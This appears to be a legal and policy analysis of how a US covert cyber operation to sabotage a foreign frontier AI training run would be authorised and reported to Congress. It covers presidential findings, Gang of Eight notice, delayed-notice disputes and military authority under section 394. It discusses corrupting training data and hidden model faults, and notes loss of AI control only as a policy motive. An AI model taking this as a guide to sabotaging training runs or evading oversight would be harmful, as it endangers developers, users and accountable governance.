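The example case shows why Brecher's objection still has force. An attack on the developer's rented machines could harm a company and its customers in a friendly country. If the President signs a finding on day 30, the intelligence committees would normally receive it before the sabotage starts and could ask about those machines. If Cyber Command carries out the same attack under section 394, the defense committees might receive written notice up to 48 hours afterward. If Pentagon lawyers decide the operation is not legally "sensitive", those committees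 might first hear of it at a quarterly briefing. For an attack early in a quarter, that briefing could come after day 120.

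## Writing and approving a presidential finding

If government lawyers conclude that sabotaging a training run would be covert action, the President normally has to sign a finding before it starts. A 1991 law sets most of what a finding must contain. *Covert Action*, a Congressional Research Service history (Cumming, 2006), describes a directive that President Reagan issued in 1987 after the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. The directive required written findings and prohibited retroactive ones. Any later President could have revoked it without asking Congress, but the 1991 law made both rules binding.

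### What the President must put in writing

Under section 3093(a), the President must determine that the action is "necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives" and important to national security. Almost any operation against a frontier AI project would count as important. Necessity is harder to show, because something less dangerous might work. In the example case, for instance, officials could ask the friendly government to switch off the rented machines. Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, argues that the necessity requirement helps ensure that officials have compared covert action with the alternatives. Deeks had recently been a lawyer at the National Security Council (NSC), where senior officials debate security policy for the President. But Congress did not define "necessary", and nobody outside the executive branch has to agree that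 the test is met.

The word "identifiable" also matters. "Stopping a dangerous training run" describes an operation, not a foreign policy objective. The objective might be to keep the developer's government from gaining a decisive military advantage, or to prevent an AI system from escaping human control. If officials mainly fear a loss of control, they might share their evidence with the developer, who presumably fears it too. Sharing it would be pointless if they expect the developer to keep control and its government to exploit the resulting system.

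The President can approve a covert action without a written finding only if the United States must act immediately and there is no time to write one. Someone must then record the decision as the President makes it, and a written finding must follow within 48 hours. The President in the example case has ten days between the intelligence judgment and the decision, so this exception would not apply.

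Apart from that exception, a finding cannot approve anything that has already happened. If officers start interfering with the training run on day 25, the President cannot make their actions lawful by signing a finding on day 30.

The finding must name every agency that will pay for the operation or take a significant part in it. If the CIA leads and the NSA provides access to the developer's network, the President must list both.

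The rule on third parties is looser, since the President must disclose whether they will take part but need not name them. Under the bill that President Bush vetoed in 1990, asking a foreign government or private citizen to carry out a covert action would itself have been covert action. According to Cumming, Bush welcomed the removal of that language the following year. A separate presidential order still bars the CIA from asking anyone else, including an ally, to do what American law forbids.

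### Money and the plan for exposure

Section 3094(c) of the U.S. Code prohibits every federal agency from spending money on a covert action until the President has issued a finding. The ban covers appropriated money and any other funds available to the agency, so an agency could not avoid it by spending a gift from an ally. The ban gives officials a practical reason to ask for the signed finding before they commit resources.

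Congress did not specify when preparation becomes part of the covert action. An agency could spend heavily on planning, or on network access that it classifies as intelligence collection, before the President decides whether to approve the action.

Since 2014, the law has also required the President to prepare a written plan for responding if a covert action becomes public without authorization. It requires one for each "type of activity" rather than each operation, so officials could perhaps reuse a general plan for cyber operations. A general plan would be of little use in the example case, because officials would need to know who would call the friendly government, what they would tell the company that owns the rented machines, and whether the President would admit responsibility. They would also need to prepare for retaliation against American data centers.

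### Who reviews a draft

Deeks writes that various administrations have set up a group of lawyers from different agencies to examine draft findings. Section 3093 does not require this review or any other before the President signs a finding.

Caroline Krass described the process to senators in *Questions for the Record* before becoming the CIA's general counsel in 2014. The general counsel works with senior lawyers from the Justice, State and Defense Departments, among others, to check that the proposal complies with American law and to identify any possible breach of international law. The Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies, and the director's lawyer also helps ensure that the CIA obeys the law, as a nominee for the lawyer's post told the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025).

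Especially hard legal questions can go to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the rest of the executive branch. Joshua Simmons, then the nominee for CIA general counsel, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that novel legal issues and disagreements between agencies are reasons to consult the office (*Additional Prehearing Questions for Joshua Simmons*, 2025). Sabotaging an AI training run would probably involve both.

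Other departments can also object on policy grounds. Chesney (2013), in *Computer Network Operations and U.S. Domestic Law*, notes that preparing a finding usually involves departments with competing interests, which have reason to seek changes or oppose the plan. For example, Axios' *The CIA's new license to cyberattack* (2020) reports that, according to former officials, the Treasury Department long resisted proposals to attack foreign banks' data because other countries might retaliate against American banks. In the example case, the State Department could raise the risk to relations with the friendly country. If CIA officers were working there, they would have to keep the American ambassador informed. An ambassador who objected could send the dispute back to Washington.

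The review is less likely to catch a bad forecast. Lawyers can ask whether the evidence supports the claim that the finished model will be dangerous, but few of them could evaluate a partly trained model. Unless the NSC brings in technical experts who did not produce the original forecast, everyone debating the operation may be relying on the same assumption.

All of these reviewers also work for the President, who can replace them. In autumn 2025 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, replaced a career lawyer as the agency's general counsel. Rangappa (2025), in *Friday Round Up! 10/17/25*, suspected that this was done to get findings approved, but offered no direct evidence. Whatever the motive, Ellis then held both a senior operational post and the job of checking whether operations were legal. Cotton (2026), in *Cotton Statement on Confirmation of Intel Nominees*, announced in January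 that Simmons had been confirmed as general counsel.

Krass told senators that if the Justice Department found a covert action illegal under American law, the general counsel should advise the CIA director to end it. Krass also promised to inform the intelligence committees if the director ignored that advice. This safeguard is useful, but it depends on who the general counsel is.

### Computer crime law

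A finding cannot authorize a violation of the Constitution or any federal statute. This might seem to rule out most cyber sabotage, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to damage computers without authorization. The act covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce, and the machines in the example case might well qualify.

Congress exempted "lawfully authorized" investigative, protective and intelligence activities of American law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The exemption does not mention sabotage, but another part of the intelligence laws defines "intelligence activities" to include covert action, so a CIA operation under a valid finding is probably exempt.

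The exemption covers only "lawfully authorized" activity, so the finding's wording matters to the officers who carry it out. Those who exceed its limits, or whose agency the President failed to list, may not be able to rely on the exemption.

Private contractors are in a weaker position because the exemption covers the activity of government agencies. A firm working under close CIA direction could argue that its work is the agency's activity, but a firm acting on its own could not. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Chertoff, 2026) describes President Trump's August 2026 order to create a program for private-sector hacking. The order concerns international cybercrime, so it would be a poor basis for attacking a company training an AI model.

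### US citizens who work for the developer

The Supreme Court has recognized since 1957 that Americans abroad keep constitutional protections against their own government. Degrading a model does not obviously violate the rights of Americans who help build it, but officials might need to spy on those Americans first, which requires separate approval.

CIA rules require the agreement of the agency's general counsel and the approval of the CIA director and the Attorney General for electronic surveillance or a physical search aimed at an American abroad. Some cases also require an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. Officials may have to document probable cause that the person is an agent, officer or employee of a foreign power. An engineer at a company with government support might not meet that description. The President cannot use a finding to set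 aside the surveillance statute.

Sabotage that endangered people would create a far more serious problem. Federal law makes it a crime for an American to murder another American abroad. In 2010 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that this law did not prevent the government from killing a US citizen who was a leader of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. But the opinion assumed an attack on an enemy leader in an ongoing armed conflict, as Simmons noted in his answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (*Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Joshua Simmons*, 2025). The United States is not at war with the developer in the example case, so government lawyers could not use the opinion's reasoning to approve an operation likely to kill American staff. The finding should therefore prohibit methods that could cause a fire or another dangerous accident.

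### Effects inside the United States

Section 3093(f) prohibits any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". As with the definition of covert action, the test is intention. If sabotage makes a foreign model perform badly, American journalists may report that the developer has fallen behind, and members of Congress may vote on AI policy believing this. The government would have misled its own citizens but would not have broken this rule unless it meant to influence them.

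A cover story would be riskier. Suppose officials secretly tell foreign reporters that the developer bought faulty chips, knowing that American newspapers will repeat the claim. The officials could argue that they meant to deceive only the developer. But the operation would be illegal if they also hoped to persuade Congress that existing export controls were working.

Deeks has proposed a stricter rule for the government's own high-risk AI systems. It would cover uses with "a high likelihood" of influencing American politics as well as those intended to do so. A similar rule for covert action would make it harder to excuse a false story that officials knew would reach the American public.

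Corrupting the developer's data or models could also harm Americans. If the developer publishes the finished model, American companies and researchers may use it without knowing that their own government has damaged it. Other developers may train new models on its output. A hidden fault could then end up in software that an American hospital relies on.

Congress did not write section 3093 with this danger in mind. The section's ban on domestic influence covers politics and opinion, not defective software. Lawyers could argue that a finding cannot authorize foreseeable damage at home, because covert action must aim at conditions abroad. The government would reply that its purpose is still foreign and the domestic harm is incidental. The safest solution is to forbid methods whose effects would survive in a published model, because warning American users later could expose the operation.

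### How far international law binds the President

Congress barred findings that violate the Constitution or a statute but did not mention international law. Chesney found nothing in the text or history of the covert action law to show that Congress meant to authorize breaches of international law, but acknowledged that someone could argue from the omission that it did.

The answer depends partly on the kind of treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* explains that a self-executing treaty takes effect in American law without further legislation and has the same status as a federal statute. American courts can enforce other treaties only after Congress passes legislation. Customary international law consists of rules that states follow because they believe they are legally obliged to.

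Krass told the Senate that the UN Charter and the Geneva Conventions are not self-executing and do not legally bind covert action. Lawfare's *Covert Action and International Law Compliance* quotes her view that Congress left the President free to approve a covert action that violates such a treaty or customary law, unless a statute requires compliance. Simmons took much the same position in 2025. Both nominees said that in covert action the United States generally complies with international law "to the extent possible," which leaves the government to decide what is possible.

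Combe's *The Covert Action Statute* also concludes that domestic law allows the President to break treaties that are not self-executing, as well as customary rules that Congress has not put into a statute. But Combe thinks the CIA must obey self-executing treaties. Opinio Juris' *Contra CIA, Non-Self-Executing Treaties Are Still the Supreme Law of the Land* (2015) rejects the CIA's position. The Constitution describes all US treaties as supreme law and requires the President to see that the laws are faithfully executed. If that duty covers treaties that courts cannot enforce, ordering a breach would violate the Constitution, and a finding could not authorize it. The argument is serious, but executive branch lawyers have not adopted it, and courts are unlikely to get the chance to rule on a secret operation.

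Krass did expect international law to affect the decision. If a plan would break a treaty, the general counsel should tell the CIA director, who must make sure the President and the NSC know this and consider what would happen if the operation became public. The CIA should then inform the intelligence committees. In practice, this makes a breach of international law a policy risk for the President to weigh.

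That risk may be fairly low if the sabotage only degrades data. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen examine possible cyber sabotage of China's AI development, though they stress they are not advocating it. They find no rule of international law against sabotage as such, and they consider corrupting training data unlikely to count as a use of force, which the UN Charter generally prohibits. It might still be illegal intervention if it coerced China in matters that international law leaves to each state, but they think carefully designed operations could avoid this.

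Corn and Jensen also conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to amount to an armed attack or an imminent one, so the United States could not claim self-defense. Without that claim, a Stuxnet-like attack that destroyed equipment in a data center would be hard to justify, because many lawyers consider Stuxnet a use of force. The President therefore has a legal reason, as well as a humanitarian one, to rule out physical damage.

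Their essay deals with operations against China and does not consider machines in a third country. Chesney cites a report that the Office of Legal Counsel drafted an opinion in 2010 that would have required permission from the countries whose servers were involved in cyber operations outside a war zone. It is unclear whether the draft applied to covert action. In the example case, seeking permission could expose the plan, but acting without it could damage relations with a friendly country and might violate its sovereignty.

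### The 2018 finding and standing authority

A President can write a finding for one operation or give an agency continuing authority to conduct many. Yahoo News reported in July 2020 that President Trump had signed a broad finding on CIA cyber operations in 2018. According to World Politics Review's *Don’t Rush to Judge the CIA’s Covert Cyber Offensive*, previous findings had usually set a foreign policy objective, such as stopping Iran from building a nuclear weapon, and the White House still had to approve individual operations. The 2018 finding instead focused on "a capability: covert action in cyberspace", according to the Yahoo report, as quoted in Hot Air's *Secret Trump order gives CIA more powers to launch cyberattacks* (2020).

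The finding reportedly covered China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and potentially other targets. It allowed the CIA to approve many operations without going back to the NSC. Officials under President Obama had sometimes discussed a proposal for months or years, but a former official told the Yahoo reporters that under the finding the CIA could go "from idea to approval in weeks". Axios reported that the finding also relaxed limits on attacking banks and lowered the standard of proof for targeting charities, media organizations and other private bodies suspected of working for hostile intelligence services.

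In *The CIA, Covert Action and Operations in Cyberspace*, Chesney (2020) was not especially alarmed by the finding and thought the long delays showed a need for change. The CIA had reportedly carried out more than a dozen operations, but Chesney noted that the reporters had not alleged that any were illegal. The finding apparently weakened a ban on damaging critical infrastructure such as petrochemical plants, though Chesney suggested that it might only let the CIA prepare for such attacks, or permit them in limited circumstances.

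The argument about speed has some force for AI, because a year-long review is useless against a 120-day training run. But officials do not need permanent authority to avoid that delay. In the example case, the President has ten days to write a specific finding, and officials could prepare a draft before the intelligence judgment is final.

Standing authority also weakens one of the main benefits of a finding. Chesney wrote in 2013 that the President's signature prevents a later claim of ignorance about a controversial operation. A President who signed a general finding years earlier could truthfully claim never to have heard of the attack on this developer. A successor might not have signed anything, because section 3093 sets no expiry date for findings. Presidents can choose to review existing findings. According to the journalist David Sanger, whose account Chesney quotes, President Obama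 had to review and renew the findings behind Stuxnet.

If the developer's country were one of those named in 2018, the CIA might treat sabotage of the training run as an operation under the existing finding. The law would still require notice to Congress if the attack were a "significant undertaking", meaning a major new step under an approved finding. But the President would not have to determine that this attack was necessary.

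It is not publicly known whether the 2018 finding is still in force. No public report appears to show that President Biden revoked or narrowed it, or that President Trump replaced it after returning to office. But the CIA's interest in cyber operations has grown. Otto (2026), in *CIA’s Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates*, reports that the agency has promoted its Center for Cyber Intelligence to a full mission center, which gives the center higher priority and better access to resources.

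### A finding for the example case

The table below outlines a specific finding for the example case beside a vague one that might still satisfy section 3093.

| Subject | Specific finding | Vague finding | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Prevent the developer's government from gaining a named military advantage | Protect the United States from dangerous foreign AI | An identifiable foreign policy objective |
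| Necessity | Explains why diplomacy and other measures would fail before day 120 | States that the action is necessary | The President's determination, but no reasons |
| Target and effect | Degrade this training run, without physical damage | Disrupt hostile AI capabilities | No set level of detail |
| Rented machines | Excludes them, or requires the host government's consent | Does not mention them | No specific rule |
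| Participants | CIA in the lead, NSA providing access, no third parties | CIA, NSA and Defense Department, with third parties as needed | Names of all significant US agencies; whether third parties will take part |
| Americans at the developer | Forbids methods that endanger staff; requires separate approval for surveillance | Requires compliance with the law | No violation of the Constitution or a statute |
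| Published models | Forbids faults that could reach American users | Does not mention them | No specific rule |
| Duration | Ends on day 120, or earlier if analysts withdraw their judgment | No end date | No time limit |
| Exposure | Comes with a plan for this developer and host country | Relies on a general plan for cyber operations | A written plan for each type of activity |

The vague finding has some advantages for the executive branch. It reveals less if it leaks, and officials do not have to return to the President whenever the developer moves its work to another building. The President could also put detailed limits in separate instructions. But anyone who saw only the finding would not know about those limits, and the President's staff could relax them without amending the finding.

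Under the vague finding, the CIA could move on to another developer, or attack a power plant that supplies a data center, and still claim to be disrupting hostile AI capabilities. Investigators would struggle to show that officers had exceeded their authority. If analysts conclude on day 60 that the model is less dangerous than they feared, the specific finding requires the CIA to stop, but under the vague one it could continue without asking the President again.

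## Notifying Congress and restricting notice to the Gang of Eight

Once the President has signed a finding, section 3093(c) of Title 50 allows three ways to inform Congress. The President can notify both intelligence committees before the operation starts, notify only the Gang of Eight before it starts, or tell nobody in Congress until later. In the example case, the choice determines whether 44 legislators, eight or none know about the sabotage while the training run is under way. Military cyber operations follow separate notice rules.

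### Full, restricted and delayed notice

Full notice is the ordinary procedure. The U.S. Code requires the President to report the finding in writing to both committees "as soon as possible" after approving it and before the covert action begins. It sets no minimum interval between the report and the start of the action. If the CIA were ready to act on the evening of day 30, a report delivered that afternoon would comply, although few members would have had time to read it.

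The President may report the finding to the Gang of Eight alone only if the President determines that limiting access is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The President may also include other congressional leaders. The majority and minority parties each supply two members from each chamber, so each party normally has four seats, regardless of the size of the majority.

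The statute does not define "extraordinary circumstances." In a report posted by the Senate Intelligence Committee, the House and Senate negotiators who settled the 1991 law said they meant restricted notice for operations of "such extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible should know about them. They expected the President to limit knowledge within the executive branch in the same way.

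A reviewer can check a decision to restrict notice against that expectation. In the example case, analysts, CIA officers, NSA operators and lawyers from several departments would know about the sabotage before it began. If a hundred officials already know, it is hard to argue that telling 40 more legislators would be the main danger to secrecy. The President could reply that the operation depends on a source inside the developer, or that a leak would humiliate the friendly government that hosts the rented machines. Nobody outside the executive branch decides whether those reasons are good enough.

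Delayed notice applies when the President has told neither the committees nor the Gang of Eight in advance. The President must then "fully inform" the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why there was no prior notice. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) notes that a President who skips prior notice apparently can no longer limit the later report to the Gang of Eight. DeVine instead describes a duty to inform the full committees in a timely fashion after every restricted notice. The statute's text does not support that reading, which would bring nearly every restricted finding before the full committees fairly soon.

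The chairman of each committee must receive a copy of the signed finding, whichever kind of notice the President chooses. The statute does not require that the ranking minority members or the party leaders receive one.

### Forty members left out

The Senate Intelligence Committee has 17 members, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Calendars for March 24, 2026*, and the House Intelligence Committee's *HPSCI Members* page lists 27. Only four of these 44 legislators, the two chairmen and the two senior minority members, belong to the Gang of Eight, so restricted notice excludes the other 40. These numbers may change when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

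The exclusion matters most on a closely divided committee. In July 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee approved the President's nominee for Director of National Intelligence by nine votes to eight, with all nine Republicans in favor and the seven Democrats and one independent against (*Results of Committee Executive Business Meeting*, 2026). If the committee divided the same way over a covert action, a single doubtful Republican could give the objectors a majority. But under restricted notice, the chairman would be the only Republican on the committee who knew of the operation.

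The executive branch sometimes briefs an even smaller group, only the four committee heads, on sensitive intelligence collection. The Congressional Research Service found no apparent basis for this in statute or committee rules, but DeVine reports that the committees have accepted it. If the NSA had entered the developer's network on day 5 to gather intelligence, most committee members might not have known about it either. They would then have had no warning on day 30 that sabotage was possible.

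### The changes of 2010

In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee tried to take the decision about restricted notice away from the President. Its bill would have replaced the Gang of Eight provision with procedures written by the committees. The White House said the President's advisers would recommend a veto. The Senate committee preferred to keep the Gang of Eight and tighten the rules around it. The House eventually accepted the Senate's version, which became law in 2010.

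Since then, a President who restricts notice has had to give the reasons in writing. Within 180 days of submitting them, the President must either open the finding to all members of both committees or submit a new statement that the restriction is still essential. Each new statement starts another 180 days, and Congress set no limit on renewals. Under the statute, the renewal statement goes only to the Gang of Eight, although the Congressional Research Service describes it as going to all committee members. The other members have no right to read the reasons for the restriction.

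When only the Gang of Eight has received a finding, the President must tell every committee member that it exists and give them a general description of it. The description need only be "consistent with the reasons for not yet fully informing all members", so it can be vaguer when the President has a stronger case for secrecy. The statute sets no deadline for the description.

The President must also keep a record of which members received the finding and on what date. This record could help an investigator years later if officials and legislators disagree about who knew. But the statute does not require anyone to send it to Congress.

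In 2010, Congress made clear that the committees may ask for the legal basis of a covert action along with other information about it. In the example case, they could ask how government lawyers dealt with the rented machines and the American staff. Agencies must supply what a committee requests, but only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters.

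### New steps under an old finding

Section 3093(d) requires written notice of any significant change in a covert action and of any significant undertaking under an existing finding. Otherwise, a committee that received a broad finding years ago might know nothing about the latest attack under it. The President must give this notice in the same manner as for a new finding, normally before the new step begins, and can restrict it to the Gang of Eight on the same grounds.

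In 2010 Congress listed six questions for the President to consider in deciding whether an undertaking is significant:

- Does it involve a significant risk of loss of life?
- Does it require broader authority than officials already have?
- Will it use significant funds or other resources?
- Do the separate rules on intelligence funding require notice of it?
- Does it create a significant risk of exposing intelligence sources or methods?
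- Could its exposure foreseeably do serious damage to US diplomatic relations?

Congress did not specify how many of these must be true. The sabotage in the example case clearly raises the diplomatic risk, because part of the attack could hit machines in a friendly country. It probably also risks exposing sources, since the developer would look for whoever gave the attackers access. A President who applied the list honestly could hardly conclude that the operation was insignificant.

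The President might never see the list, however. If the CIA acted under the broad 2018 finding, someone at the agency would have to recognize that attacking a frontier training run differed from its other work and tell the White House. If the agency treated the attack as routine, the committees would get no separate notice. The agency would still have a general duty to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" of covert actions, but officials could try to satisfy it with a later briefing.

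An operation can also become more serious after it starts. Suppose that on day 30 the President approved only corrupting data, and by day 60 the model was still improving. If officials then wanted to damage equipment, that would be a significant change, and Congress would be entitled to a new notice. If the original finding ruled out physical damage, the President would first have to sign a new finding.

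### What members can do with the information

Members who receive notice can question officials, object to the plan and urge the President to change it. They cannot veto it, and secrecy rules bar them from making it public. Senator Howard Baker secured a clause in the 1980 oversight law clarifying that a covert action does not need the committees' approval.

Objections have sometimes worked anyway. The Congressional Research Service cites L. Britt Snider, who wrote a history of the CIA's relations with Congress, as saying that an administration would think carefully before going ahead without the members' agreement. Peter Hoekstra, then the senior Republican on the House committee, said in 2009 that he had complained to President George W. Bush at least once and got a policy changed. He was impatient with colleagues who claimed they had been powerless.

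In a 2006 letter about an NSA surveillance program, Jane Harman, who had been the committee's senior Democrat, complained that members at restricted briefings "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel", or discuss the issues with committee colleagues. That program was not a covert action, but her complaint applies especially to AI sabotage, because a chairman who could not consult an expert would have to rely on the forecast about the model from the officials proposing the attack.

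Restricted notice also makes it harder to demand documents, because the statute gives that right to the committees, not to individual members. A committee can't easily vote to request the evidence for an operation that almost none of its members know about.

The legislators who created the Gang of Eight in 1980 expected its members to decide when to inform the full intelligence committees. Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill, said the committees would hear of an operation "at such time the eight leaders determine is appropriate". The committees were supposed to write procedures for this. As of 2013, the Congressional Research Service found that their rules did not appear to contain any, and participants in Congress said that the procedures that did exist had come from the executive branch. The 2010 amendments also weaken Huddleston's position, since they make the President responsible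 for opening a restricted finding to the other members. A senator who briefed colleagues on day 31 could cite the legislators' intent in 1980 but no written rule.

### Cutting off the money

Congress can limit covert action through its control of funding, though this works slowly. The CIA usually pays for a new covert action from its Reserve for Contingencies, which Congress fills each year. The agency must notify the appropriate committees before releasing money from the reserve but does not need their consent. If legislators dislike an operation, they can refuse to refill the reserve or pass a law denying money for that activity, in which case section 3094(b) forbids intelligence agencies to spend anything on it.

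Congress can ban a covert operation in secret. The annual intelligence authorization act has a classified schedule of spending with the same legal force as the public text, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). But the Appropriations Committees of both chambers receive the classified annex that contains the schedule, and any senator may read the annex under the Intelligence Committee's rules. Gang of Eight members who proposed a ban would therefore have to reveal something about the operation to people the President had decided not to tell.

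They would also need a majority in both chambers and the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The committee sent its 2027 bill to the Senate on August 5, 2026, for a fiscal year that began on October 1. A funding ban could stop a sabotage campaign that lasted years, but it is unlikely to stop an operation with only 90 days to run.

### The claim that the President may delay notice

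Presidents and Congress have disagreed for decades about how long the executive branch may wait before telling Congress about a covert action "in a timely fashion." Congress used that phrase in 1974, when it first required reports on CIA covert actions, but did not define it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006).

The phrase became more important in 1980. President Carter had told the intelligence committees about the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran only after it was over. Most members reportedly understood the need for secrecy, but Senator Birch Bayh suggested notifying a smaller group "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Congress responded by creating the Gang of Eight and kept delayed notice as a fallback. The press report *Congress Was Warned of Notification Law Leeway* quotes Lloyd Cutler, who had been Carter's White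 House counsel, as later saying that the wording gave the President "a little leeway, but certainly not 12 or 18 months".

Cutler was responding to President Reagan, who had sold arms to Iran for months without telling Congress. On December 17, 1986, Charles Cooper, head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, defended withholding notice in *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)*.

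Cooper started from the President's constitutional power over foreign affairs. He relied on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Supreme Court called the President the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. He argued that secret diplomacy and intelligence operations are central to that power, that Congress cannot take it away by statute, and that lawyers should therefore resolve any ambiguity in a reporting law in the President's favor. He therefore read "in a timely fashion" to mean as soon as the President judges that telling the committees will not interfere with the operation's success. He concluded that the President has "virtually unfettered discretion" over the timing.

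The opinion has weaknesses, some of which Cooper acknowledged. In *Curtiss-Wright* the President was acting with Congress's permission, so the Court did not need to decide what he could do against Congress's wishes. Cooper noted this objection and rejected it. He also admitted in a footnote that he wrote under urgent time pressure and did not try to analyze all the arguments on both sides. He also had to explain away Huddleston's statement in 1980 that a President who lawfully withheld prior notice "would not be able to claim the identical authority" to withhold timely notice.

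Part of Cooper's argument depends on the facts of 1986, when Americans were being held captive in Lebanon. He cited the President's duty to protect citizens abroad, which would matter little in the example case unless the developer's American staff were in danger. His argument about secrecy still applies, because telling Congress before day 120 might expose the sabotage. Under his test, the President could therefore wait until the training run had ended.

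The delay could last much longer if the President planned to sabotage several runs. Cooper thought closely related operations could count as a single undertaking, and the President could wait until all of them were finished to notify Congress. He also thought the President could draw on the CIA's contingency reserve without giving the usual notice, so the committees might not learn of the operations from their funding either.

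### Congress's answer

After the Iran-Contra scandal, the Senate passed a bill to require notice within 48 hours, but it never reached the House floor. The first Bush administration tried to settle the dispute without legislation. In May 1989 William Barr, Cooper's successor, drafted a letter to Senator William Cohen that gave the 1986 opinion a narrower meaning. Rostow sent the draft to the national security adviser in *Response to Senator Cohen on 48 Hour Notification and Covert Action* (1989). Barr wrote that the President would be obliged to inform Congress once the need for secrecy had passed, and that existing procedures required the administration to reconsider any delay beyond 48 hours at least every ten days. If a President followed that practice today and stayed silent until day 120, officials would have reviewed the decision several times.

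That October the White House and leading senators reached an understanding. The Los Angeles Times' *White House, Senators Said to Agree on Covert Policy* quoted a source who said that lawmakers would usually be told of covert actions beforehand or "in a few days". The President could still refuse on constitutional grounds in very unusual cases.

President Bush confirmed this in letters to the committees, and the negotiators of the 1991 law printed one of the letters in their report. The negotiators kept the words "in a timely fashion" but rejected Cooper's interpretation and said they understood the phrase to mean "within a few days". They also conceded that if the Constitution allows a longer delay, a statute cannot forbid it. They wrote that only the courts could settle that question and that neither committee had ever accepted the President's claim.

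When he signed the law, Bush (1991) repeated that he intended to follow the letters but reserved a constitutional power to withhold information whose disclosure could seriously harm foreign relations or national security. Robert Gates, his nominee to run the CIA, said he would consider resigning if a President withheld notice for more than a few days.

The Justice Department still publishes the 1986 opinion on its website, but a reviewer should treat a delay of more than a few days as a breach of the statute as Congress understood it. If the President claims constitutional authority for the delay, the dispute is about whether that authority exists, and the vagueness of "timely" does not justify the delay.

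### Who knows what in the example case

The table shows the example case under each kind of notice, assuming the sabotage starts soon after the President approves it. Delayed notice has two columns because Congress's view of it differs from the view in the 1986 opinion.

| Day | Full notice | Restricted notice | Delayed notice, as Congress reads the law | Delayed notice, under the 1986 opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
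| 30: President approves the sabotage | All 44 committee members receive a written report before it starts | The Gang of Eight receives the finding and written reasons; the other 40 members should learn that it exists and get a general description | Nobody in Congress knows | Nobody in Congress knows |
| About 35 | Members can question officials and object | Only the Gang of Eight can make an informed objection | All 44 members receive a full report and the reasons for the delay | Nobody in Congress knows |
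| 120: training run ends | Members can examine the result | The 40 members still have only the general description | Members can examine the result | The President may still be waiting for a safe moment |
| 210: review falls due | No review needed | The President opens the finding to all 44 members or renews the restriction | No review needed | No review needed |

The description given to the 40 excluded members might be a single sentence stating that the President has approved a covert action concerning foreign advanced technology. It need not name the country or the developer, or mention the rented machines or the American employees. Some members might have seen the day 20 intelligence judgment and could guess the missing details. If they read in a newspaper that the developer was having trouble with its new model, they could suspect sabotage, but the President would not have to confirm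 it.

The 180-day review comes too late to affect this operation, because it falls on day 210, 90 days after the training run ends. The President would probably still have reasons for secrecy then, since the friendly government might not know what had happened on its territory and the CIA might want to use the same method again. Renewing the restriction on notice would extend it to day 390, and the President could renew it again after that.

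Under Congress's reading of the law, delayed notice would leave the committees better informed than restricted notice. All 44 members would have a full report by about day 35, leaving 85 days to press for the sabotage to stop. Under restricted notice, 40 of them might never get a full report. A President who wanted to keep the operation from the full committees would do better to brief the Gang of Eight on day 30, which would also avoid the constitutional dispute.

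## When the military carries out the sabotage

If government lawyers decide that section 394 of Title 10 covers the sabotage of a training run, the President can order the armed forces to do it without signing a finding. US Cyber Command would probably carry it out. Its planners would write a concept of operations, which describes the target, the method and the risks, and send it up the chain of command for approval. The Pentagon would tell the defense committees after the attack.

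### Who can approve the attack

Under section 394, the President or the Secretary of Defense must authorize a clandestine cyber operation. Congress did not require a written order, a statement of reasons or a determination that the operation is necessary.

In 2018, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), a classified document that replaced an Obama directive requiring White House review of significant cyber operations. The law firm Wiley, in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), describes NSPM-13 as delegating the Secretary of Defense's Title 10 powers so that Cyber Command could attack more quickly. According to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering "Unprecedented" Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*, the memorandum let the Pentagon start operations without first getting White House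 approval.

Outsiders cannot tell how far down the chain of command the delegation reaches. If Cyber Command's commander can approve some attacks, lawyers have to reconcile that with section 394, which names only the President and the Secretary. They could argue that the Secretary's standing approval of a type of operation is enough. Such an approval would have the same weakness as a broad finding, because nobody senior would have to decide whether to attack a particular developer.

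The NSPM-13 process is classified, but Wiley's lawyers write that President Trump's August 2026 program for private hacking of foreign criminal groups resembles NSPM-13 "in many respects". That program requires officials to approve every operation in writing and coordinate it with the State, Treasury, Defense and Justice Departments and the intelligence agencies. If NSPM-13 has a similar step, the State Department could raise the problem of the rented machines before Cyber Command attacked them. But the resemblance may not extend that far, and consultation alone would not give the department a veto.

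In the example case, the President approves the sabotage personally, so officials do not need the delegation. The delegation would matter if officials treated the attack as covered by an existing permission, in which case the President might learn of it afterward or not at all.

Civilian supervision below the Secretary is limited. Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary for cyber policy, has some control over Cyber Command's equipment, budget and readiness. But she told the House Armed Services Committee that her post gives her no control over operational matters, which stay in the military chain of command (Sutton 2026, *On CYBERCOM Posture*). She could advise the Secretary against sabotaging a training run but could not order the commander to stop.

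### What has changed since 2018

The Biden administration began a review of NSPM-13, according to PubKGroup. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) cites four unnamed people who said the White House planned to re-examine it. The government has not published the outcome of either review, so an investigator would have to ask which version was in force on day 30.

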